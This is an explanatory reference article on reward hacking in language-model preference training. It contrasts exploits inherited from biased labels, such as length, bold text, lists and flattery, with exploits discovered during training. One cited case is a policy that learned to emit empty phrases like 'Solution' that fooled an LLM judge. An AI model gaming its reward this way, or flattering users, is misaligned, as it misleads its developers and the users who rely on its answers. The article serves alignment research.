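# Exploits inherited from preference data and exploits discovered against a live reward model

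## What are inherited and discovered exploits?

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers steer it towards answers people judge to be better. By then the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. Developers collect comparisons, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a verdict on which is better. They use comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or helpfulness are hard to specify with a single correct reply.

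The comparisons provide only a proxy for quality, though. An exploit is a behaviour that raises a model's score on the proxy without improving its answers. Researchers also use the term reward hacking, and they use over-optimisation for cases where the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

An inherited exploit is one that the preference data already rewarded, for instance because the people comparing answers tended to pick the longer one. A discovered exploit is one the model finds during training, when it writes new answers and the reward model wrongly scores one of them highly. Cleaning up the preference data would help with inherited exploits but might do nothing about discovered ones. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

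### Preference data and the reward model

Preference data is a fixed set of prompts, each with two responses and a label marking the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". Another's is that Cyril Ramaphosa holds the office as of the model's last update, but that political positions change and the latest sources are worth checking. The label favours the second answer, which is more up to date but also much longer and more hedged. The label does not separate these properties, so a system that learns from many such pairs may pick up all of them.

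To turn labels into numbers, researchers assume that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons, then gives the chance that response A beats response B:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

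A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it to make the observed labels as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), averaged over the pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, this amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between winner and loser. Any feature that tends to distinguish winners from losers, such as length, can therefore gain weight, regardless of why the annotators preferred the winners. Some developers instead use an LLM judge, a language model prompted with written instructions or fine-tuned to grade responses.

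### The objective and its optimum

The language model in training is the policy, written π(y | x), the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, normally the model as it stood after imitating example answers. Maximising reward alone would be risky, because the reward model is dependable only on responses that resemble the ones in its data. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away:

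maximise E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that were unlikely under π_ref. The constant β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized, so a small β allows a large divergence.

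This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy is the reference policy with the probability of each response scaled up or down exponentially by its reward. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and one scores a single point higher, the optimal policy produces the higher scorer about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. These ratios are the same whether the extra point came from accuracy or from padding.

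### Offline training: DPO

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since that would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it by solving the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is identical for both responses, so it cancels, and the probability of a label now depends on the two policies alone. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to make the labels probable, by minimising the average of

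−log σ(β log(π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)))

where w is the winning response and l the losing one. This is the reward model's loss again, with β times the log-ratio standing where the score used to be. That log-ratio term is the implicit reward. DPO does train a reward model, then, as Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* stresses, and the policy itself is that model.

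Each update raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, and the update is stronger for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. The policy generates no responses during training. A model wrote the logged responses beforehand (in the original recipe, the reference policy), and no more are added after people label them. Training on responses already in the preference data is called offline training.

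### Online training: PPO and GRPO

In online training, the policy learns from responses it generates during training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the older of the two main methods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes what became the standard sequence of fine-tuning on example answers, training a reward model on labellers' choices, and then running PPO against that reward model.

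In each round of PPO, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty from the score. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected score. The update makes answers that beat this estimate more likely and the others less likely. PPO clips the update to limit how far one round can shift the policy. The updated policy then answers the next batch of prompts.

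Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, does not use a value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage, a number that determines how far an update raises or lowers its probability. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage as the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and a KL penalty. Developers often pair it with a checker that marks answers right (1) or wrong (0), a set-up known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

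If the scorer accepts one response in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted response gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If it accepts none, every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the policy. Training can therefore reinforce a response only after it appears in a sample, but then a single wrong acceptance among seven correct rejections strongly reinforces it.

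### Two questions and four cases

An *inherited exploit* is a behaviour that the labels in the preference data already favoured for reasons other than quality. A *discovered exploit* is a behaviour that the labels did not favour, but that the policy sampled and the scorer wrongly rewarded. Most exploits can be sorted by whether the labels favoured the behaviour and whether the policy trained on logged responses or on its own samples. Any combination is possible, which gives four cases. The table of these cases is this reference's own and does not come from the literature.

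| | Training on logged responses | Training on the policy's own samples |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels favoured the behaviour** | Inherited: answers grow longer under DPO | Inherited, by way of the reward model: answers grow longer under PPO |
| **Labels did not favour it** | Extrapolation error: under DPO, probability drifts onto responses absent from the data | Discovered: an LLM judge accepts a nonsense string |

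*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an inherited exploit, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data. The preferred responses there average 79.6 tokens (word-pieces) and the rejected ones 75.7. Models trained on such data with plain DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average. The labels slightly favoured length, and the policy trained only on logged responses. The example clearly shows inheritance only in the direction of the change, because many of the new answers were far longer than is typical of the data.

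An exploit inherited from preference data can be mistaken for one that PPO discovered in the reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of human judgements of long answers to questions, and ran PPO against it. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The longer answer had already won 55.7% of the labelled pairs, and the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. Answers of similar length from before and after training received nearly the same reward, and only about 2% of the total gain came from anything other than length.

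So online training does not imply a discovered exploit. Developers fit the reward model to the same preference data that DPO would have used, and whatever the labels favoured for bad reasons can pass into the scores and from there into the policy. Online training meets the inherited exploits and can find new ones as well. (Whether extra length is an exploit at all depends on the task. Singhal and colleagues allow that a longer answer may simply be more informative, so the charge needs a separate check on quality.)

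*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit that did not come from preference labels. The reward came from a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. In one run, the policy collapsed into replies of under 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no working or answer after them, and the judge kept accepting them. When the team tested the judge directly on one benchmark of questions from many subjects, it accepted the lone word "Solution" 69.2% of the time and a lone colon 49.2% of the time. The policy had produced the empty phrases during training, and because the judge accepted them, the updates made them more common.

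Some bad behaviour is neither inherited nor discovered by the definitions above, but comes from extrapolation error, where the model assigns wrong values to responses that the data covers thinly or not at all. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models with DPO on a single prompt, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. The probability of "Yes" often rose sharply, although nobody had labelled it as the better answer and the policy never sampled it during training for a scorer to reward. This can happen because the DPO loss constrains only the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so both can become less likely while other responses become more likely. In a more practical experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4%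 to 33.4%. An observer who sees bad behaviour after offline training may therefore wrongly blame the labels.

The closest published parallel to these distinctions is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024), which gives two prevailing explanations of why policies exploit reward models. One is that online training keeps querying the reward model on responses unlike those in its data, where it may give poor answers high scores. The other is that the learned reward contains spurious correlations. Roughly, the first leads to discovered exploits and the second to inherited ones. Both explanations were made for an explicit reward model, but DPO has no reward model separate from the policy.

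The same behaviour can also be inherited in one project and discovered in another. Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to label preference data, and Liu and colleagues note that these labels can train a reward model or optimise a policy directly. If a judge that accepts empty openers labels a dataset and the openers win some comparisons, a policy that learns from that dataset inherits the flaw, whereas the policy in Zhao's experiment had to discover it.

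## Which exploits are already present in human preference data?

An inherited exploit begins as a regularity in the labels, so researchers can look for it before training. The simplest audit compares how often a feature, such as bold text, appears in winning and losing responses. A difference doesn't explain why the winners won, so some researchers fit a regression to estimate the effect of one feature while holding others constant. Others change one feature of a response, keep the rest as similar as possible, and ask people or models to compare the two versions. Different methods can give opposite results for the same feature, as with jargon below.

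### Length and formatting

Preferred responses tend to be longer than rejected ones. The difference was small in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data) and in WebGPT, but in *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found wider gaps in word counts and formatting marks in four later collections. One is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Another is AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 compares each model's answer with one of its own. The other two are UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled, and RLHFlow, which pools many open datasets, including HH-RLHF. Each cell below gives the figure for preferred responses, then for rejected ones.

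| Dataset | Labeller | Average words | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Site visitors | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both prefer longer answers, bold text and lists, and that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. In AlpacaEval, the stronger models may simply use more bold text. The paper also reports that GPT-4 prefers answers with emojis and links and that people don't, but winning answers in Arena contain slightly more of both than losing answers, which fits a weak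 human preference better than none. GPT-4 labelled both UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval, yet the gaps between winners and losers are narrower in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 scoring each UltraFeedback answer separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which left less room for a general impression to affect the scores.

Long answers contain more lists, but raters in some datasets prefer lists even when length is held constant. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, controlling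 for length. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from people in five countries, answering in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points.

That average combines annotators with opposite preferences. Movva and colleagues had annotator identities for Community Alignment, so they could estimate a separate effect for each person. The choice between paragraphs and lists divided annotators far more than any other feature, and they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent this difference, so a policy trained on it will give lists to those people too.

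### From the labels to the policy

Such a regularity can reach the policy only if the reward model learns it. Zhang and colleagues took responses containing a format, removed the format, and had several preference models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. FsfairX, a reward model trained on the RLHFlow data, scored the version with the format higher in 95.5% of pairs for bold text, 68.5% for lists, 28.5% for exclamation marks and 15% for emojis. These preferences match its training data, where bold text and lists are more common among the winners, and emojis and exclamation marks are more common among the losers. The direction also matches for the other two formats, links and affirmative openings.

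The match between the preference data and the learned reward is weaker for Zephyr, a model trained on UltraFeedback with DPO. Its implicit reward favoured exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they were slightly less common in UltraFeedback's preferred responses than in its rejected ones. It favoured bold text only 37.5% of the time, although bold was slightly more common in the preferred responses. Differences this small in the data evidently don't determine what a model will learn.

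To control the source of the bias, the team introduced it into the data themselves. They started from UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than one point and removed every pair containing the format under study. Then they added a few pairs whose responses differed only in that format, labelled the formatted response the winner, and trained a reward model on the mixture, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

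Without any added pairs, the reward model chose the list version 51% of the time, which is chance. Adding list pairs amounting to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Bold text took more examples but ended higher, going from 57.5% to 61% at 0.14% and to 88% at 0.7%. The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. (The 57.5% is curious, since the reward model saw no bold text in its preference data. The starting model may have brought the preference with it, but with 200 test pairs the result is also only about two standard errors from chance.)

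The planted pairs were unusually easy to learn from because only the format could explain the label. In natural data, differences in content can also explain the label, so a reward model may need many more examples to learn a bias. The test pairs were also made in the same way as the planted ones. The experiment therefore shows how few examples a reward model needs in the clearest case, and the 0.7% shouldn't be used as a safety threshold for real datasets.

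Zhang and colleagues next used the biased reward models to choose responses and to train models. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so the model itself doesn't change. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, raising n from 1 to 256 increased the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model that had no planted pairs, but by less.

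For training they used the same doubly biased reward model but a different starting model, which rarely wrote bold text. In what they call offline DPO, the model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The policy had written these pairs itself, so the run was offline only in that the pairs stayed fixed once training began. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, with fresh answers and an updated reference policy in each. They also ran PPO. The table gives the results, along with the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

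| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Under iterative DPO, the share of answers containing bold text rose from about one in 270 to more than one in four. The offline and iterative runs used the same number of reward-model queries, but the updated reference policy also let the iterative run move further from its starting point, so fresh sampling may not account for the whole difference. The exploit is inherited in all three runs, because the planted labels favoured the format before any policy was trained against the reward model.

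The AlpacaEval gains are hard to interpret as gains in quality, because GPT-4 is the judge and GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time in the paired test. The length adjustment doesn't correct for this preference. On GSM8K, where answers are right or wrong, iterative DPO gained a few points and PPO lost a few.

In one of their examples, GPT-4, acting as the judge, changed its ranking of two answers because of format alone. Both answers correctly calculated that a 60-metre building casts a shadow of about 148.5 metres when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 first ranked the more rigorous answer higher, but it preferred the other one after the researchers added bold text to it without changing its content.

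### Agreement and flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) is the best-known early evidence that human preference data rewards sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The study used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a regression to predict the human choice. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though the data also rewarded truthfulness. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

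Much later work took this as the explanation for sycophancy in general. The newest audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization* by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), weakens that explanation. They object to earlier measurements because agreeing with a user who is right is just a good answer. They used a language model to grade how far each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items. They applied it to 41,783 interactions in three datasets and computed the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

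| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right or opinion was divided. The exception was Chatbot Arena on moral and interpersonal questions, where voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was in the wrong. As the stakes of the claim rose, the gap in favour of agreement grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

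Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators' role matters. Arena voters pick the answer they personally like, whereas the Community Alignment study asked people to think about values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that when most agreement in the data is deserved, a model could learn that agreement in general earns reward, even though the labels on the valid claims are correct.

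Language models may favour flattery much more than people do when they label data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues wrote 100 queries that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, and rewrote answers to make them more flattering. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. The gap matters wherever a model does the labelling, though these judges are from early 2025 and newer ones may differ.

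### Hedging and assertiveness

In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points, while giving advice without first asking a clarifying question raised it by 7. On Reddit, where the labels come from users' votes on comments, giving an unqualified answer raised it by 8. Movva and colleagues connect the HH-RLHF result with an earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues (2024) that training on this data makes models more overconfident.

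PRISM's annotators, by contrast, preferred neutral responses. The study invited them to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and a response that asserted a definitive opinion instead of staying neutral lost 8 points. A neutral, non-partisan tone gained 9. But a response that declined to express any opinion on a controversial topic lost 14 points. In Community Alignment, saying that the right choice depends on the person's circumstances changed the win rate by only about 1 point.

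Part of the conflict comes from differences in the questions. People who ask for practical help want an answer, while people who raise abortion may not want the model's opinion. Another part comes from how the feature is defined. The HH-RLHF feature groups answers like "I'm not certain, but probably X" with replies that dodge the question, and annotators have good reason to dislike evasion. A reward model fitted to these labels might learn to penalise honest uncertainty as well as evasion.

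Movva and colleagues removed queries with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness could outweigh everything else. Their figures therefore can't show whether annotators penalize a model for admitting justified doubt about a fact, the case where hedging matters most. The South African president example from the previous section doesn't answer this question either, because there the hedged answer was also the more accurate one.

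The datasets disagree about much more than hedging. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark 10,000 pairs per dataset for the same list of features. They found that labels in Reddit and Chatbot Arena often favour features that labels in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment disfavour, such as flippant jokes and an informal tone. Developers commonly pool such datasets, and the conflicting labels can then cancel out or the largest source can dominate.

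An audit also can't detect a preference for a feature that didn't vary among the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, but PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, and these responses differed mostly in tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately different values, and these differed mostly in content. The sparse features captured about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, so some of what reward models learn from these datasets remains unidentified.

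### When is a preferred feature an exploit?

None of these counts shows by itself that a feature is an exploit. People might choose lists because lists are easier to read, and researchers disagree about how to separate such a preference from a bias.

On one view, a reward should not depend on length or style at all. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw a causal diagram in which a spurious factor, such as length or flattery, affects the annotator's label directly rather than through the true reward. They argue that a good reward model should be counterfactually invariant, meaning that its reward r satisfies r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for any two levels z and z′ of the factor, where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would be with the factor at level z. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the new labels contain the same influence. Yang, Yang and colleagues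 (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also treat length and style as factors that don't cause the true reward.

One can plausibly change how flattering an answer is without changing the rest of it, but this is harder with length, since adding words usually adds content. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to write a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer, so their method enforces the weaker condition that the reward be statistically independent of length. If longer answers are better on average in some domain, this condition removes real information about quality along with the length bias.

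Bharadwaj and colleagues propose a different standard, that a reward model should favour a feature exactly as often as people do when asked about it in isolation. They rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time, collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and compared the majority verdict with the choices of reward models trained on a large open collection called Skywork. Zhang and colleagues instead consider a model unbiased if it favours each format 50% of the time when two answers differ only in format.

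Lists count as a bias by Zhang's standard but mostly as a real preference by Bharadwaj's. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, when only one answer had list-style structure, it won 65.5% of the time. People liked structure even more when the researchers isolated it, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Jargon had a smaller advantage in the training data, winning 54.4% of the time, but people liked it less in isolation than the training labels would suggest, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. The training labels probably favored answers with jargon because of something else in those answers. Jargon is therefore a much better candidate for an exploit than list-style structure.

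Even a real preference can become an exploit when a policy applies it everywhere. Zhang and colleagues accept that people may truly like some formats, but argue that training still causes problems because formatting is easier to change than content. In one pair they show, the task is to assign a news headline to a category. Both answers read "Arts & Culture", and the one in bold type won, although a three-word answer doesn't need bold type to be easy to find.

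The isolation test has a weakness too, because raters may not know enough to judge. Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and the rest generated with GPT-4, and had crowdworkers choose between a reply that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to spot. On the hardest ones, the preference model behind Claude 2 chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. A rater who is taken in has expressed a sincere preference, but the label is still wrong about quality. Users may not object, either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Defining quality as user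 satisfaction would count that flattery as an improvement, even though people who ask a factual question presumably want to know when they are mistaken.

Chatbot Arena has a preference that is harder to classify. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found there. When they read the examples, the refused requests were often toxic and the winning answers unsafe. The voters weren't confused or deceived, and the labels record what they wanted. Most developers don't want unsafe answers, so whether this counts as an exploit depends on whose idea of quality applies. Either way, the labels affect reward models. After the team reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores stayed within the margin of error.

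A correct label can also mislead a reward model about other prompts. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The annotators were right to mark down answers that raised sustainability needlessly, but a reward model that learned only that sustainability loses would also penalise it when a user asks how to cut their household's emissions.

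## How does offline training amplify a bias in its data?

For most of the preferences in the previous section, the longer or more heavily formatted answer wins only somewhat more than half the time. A policy trained on such data can show the same preference much more strongly. Much of the increase comes from the training objective, which turns the win rate into a reward and divides that reward by β.

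### From 60% of the labels to 58 to 1

Suppose two responses differ only in length, the reference policy writes them equally often, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. The odds in its favour are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that reproduces these labels is the logarithm of the odds, ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. DPO has to reproduce the same labels with its implicit reward, so at the optimum

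β × (log-ratio of the longer response − log-ratio of the shorter one) = 0.405

At β = 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 4.05. The reference policy is equally likely to write either response, so this difference is the log of the trained policy's odds of writing the longer one. Those odds are e^4.05 ≈ 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1, so the trained policy writes the longer response 98.3% of the time.

In general, the optimal policy's odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the share of the time the policy would give the longer answer.

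| Longer response wins | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of comparisons | 52% | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% of comparisons | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% of comparisons | 60% | 69% | 98% | more than 99.9% |

The policy matches the annotators only at β = 1. Developers choose smaller values to amplify the annotators' preferences. If annotators pick the correct answer 60% of the time, a policy that is correct 98% of the time is better than one that copies their error rate. But β applies to the whole reward, so a value that strengthens a weak preference for accuracy strengthens a weak preference for length just as much.

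Online training with a KL penalty has the same optimum. If developers fit a reward model to these labels and run PPO against it with β = 0.1, the best policy again favours the longer response by 58 to 1. Online training can therefore amplify a bias too, which is why Zhang's planted preference for bold text grew under both DPO and PPO.

Real policies choose among responses of many lengths, so their average length can move well beyond the average in the data. The average of any response feature, such as word count, rises with 1/β under the optimal policy, at a rate equal to the covariance between the feature and the reward. If the reference policy wrote the logged responses and the reward differences are small, that covariance is roughly the feature's average gap between winners and losers, so training shifts the feature's average by roughly that gap divided by β. In HH-RLHF, winners are on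 average 3.9 tokens longer than losers, so at β = 0.1 the predicted shift is about 39 tokens, for responses that average under 80 tokens. This estimate is rough because models other than the reference policy wrote those responses, and the response lengths are very unevenly distributed.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that whether training increases or decreases flattery depends on the covariance, under the starting policy, between endorsing the user's view and the learned reward. Flattery can therefore increase even if annotators never reward it for its own sake, as long as it tends to accompany things they do reward. The analysis assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, so it gives the direction of the pressure, but a real run may stop well short of the optimum.

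In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested this amplification with a bias of known size. They ended each response in UltraFeedback with a signature whose first name was a marker suggesting a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain names. The average bias was about 1.0 in log-odds for each attribute, enough to win about 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses. DPO started from a policy that used the names in balance and ended with one that put probability 0.96 on the favoured marker. Those are odds of 24 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 among the annotators.

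### Length under DPO

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. Winning summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and losing ones 35.2. The team used β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled 256 answers from each model. On both datasets, the models' answers were longer than those in the data, and smaller β values produced longer answers, as the formula predicts.

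On HH-RLHF with β = 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point, and afterwards only the length and the KL divergence kept rising. GPT-4 rates long answers more highly, so the early peak may partly reflect this bias.

To counter this, Park and colleagues subtracted a charge of α per token from the reward and derived the DPO loss again. The result, called R-DPO, is

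−log σ(implicit reward of w − implicit reward of l + α|w| − α|l|)

where |w| and |l| are the lengths of the winner and the loser. With α = 0.01, a winner that is 50 tokens longer starts with a lead of 0.5, enough to predict a win 62% of the time before the policy has learned anything. Training then has less left to explain and changes the policy less. When the shorter response wins, the added term is negative and the update is larger.

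The penalty kept lengths close to the starting model's. In the HH-RLHF run just described, the penalised policy improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, while its answers were about half as long and its KL divergence was under 40% of plain DPO's. Park and colleagues also compared penalised runs at small β with unpenalised runs at β = 0.5 that wrote answers of the same average length. The penalised runs won about 20% more often on HH-RLHF and 15% more often on TL;DR. They had also moved further from the reference policy, evidently through changes other than length. When penalised and unpenalised runs had the same β, the differences in win rate were not statistically significant.

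Measurements by Park and colleagues suggest that the length bias is not simply inherited from the data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the logged responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They conclude that extrapolation beyond the data drives the growth in length. Extrapolation probably contributes, since nobody labelled answers that long. But a slope of reward against length too small to show up in the logged responses can still change the average length a lot once training divides it by β.

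Part of the correlation on the policy's own answers may also come from how the implicit reward is calculated. It sums a log-ratio over the tokens, and when a policy samples its own text, the expected log-ratio at each step is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Longer samples therefore tend to have higher implicit reward, whatever the labels favoured.

The same caution applies to the regression in Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study of over-optimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, sampled summaries for held-out prompts, and regressed each summary's log-ratio on its length. Length explained more of the variance for the smallest model than for the two larger ones, and more under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features available.

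The second finding is compatible with Park's result that large values of β, which go with a tight budget, gave shorter answers. Park's result concerns how long the answers are, while the second finding concerns how much of the policy's change is in length. Under a tight budget a policy changes little, but much of that change is in length. Under a loose budget it learns more about content, and its answers also grow longer.

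Rafailov and colleagues also tested Park's penalty on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but quality still rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. The penalised model did better once they corrected the win rate for length, but it did worse than plain DPO at low KL budgets. They conclude that the penalty doesn't reduce over-optimisation and might make it worse, so length can't be the only thing that DPO over-optimises.

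### Why simple features come first

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, offer an explanation for why DPO learns some features before others. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say statements that fit or conflict with a persona, such as agreeableness. For each persona they measured distinguishability, the distance between the model's average internal representations of the fitting and the conflicting statements. The training loss fell faster for personas with higher distinguishability, whether they updated only the last layer or the whole model, and they found the same pattern with Mistral-7B.

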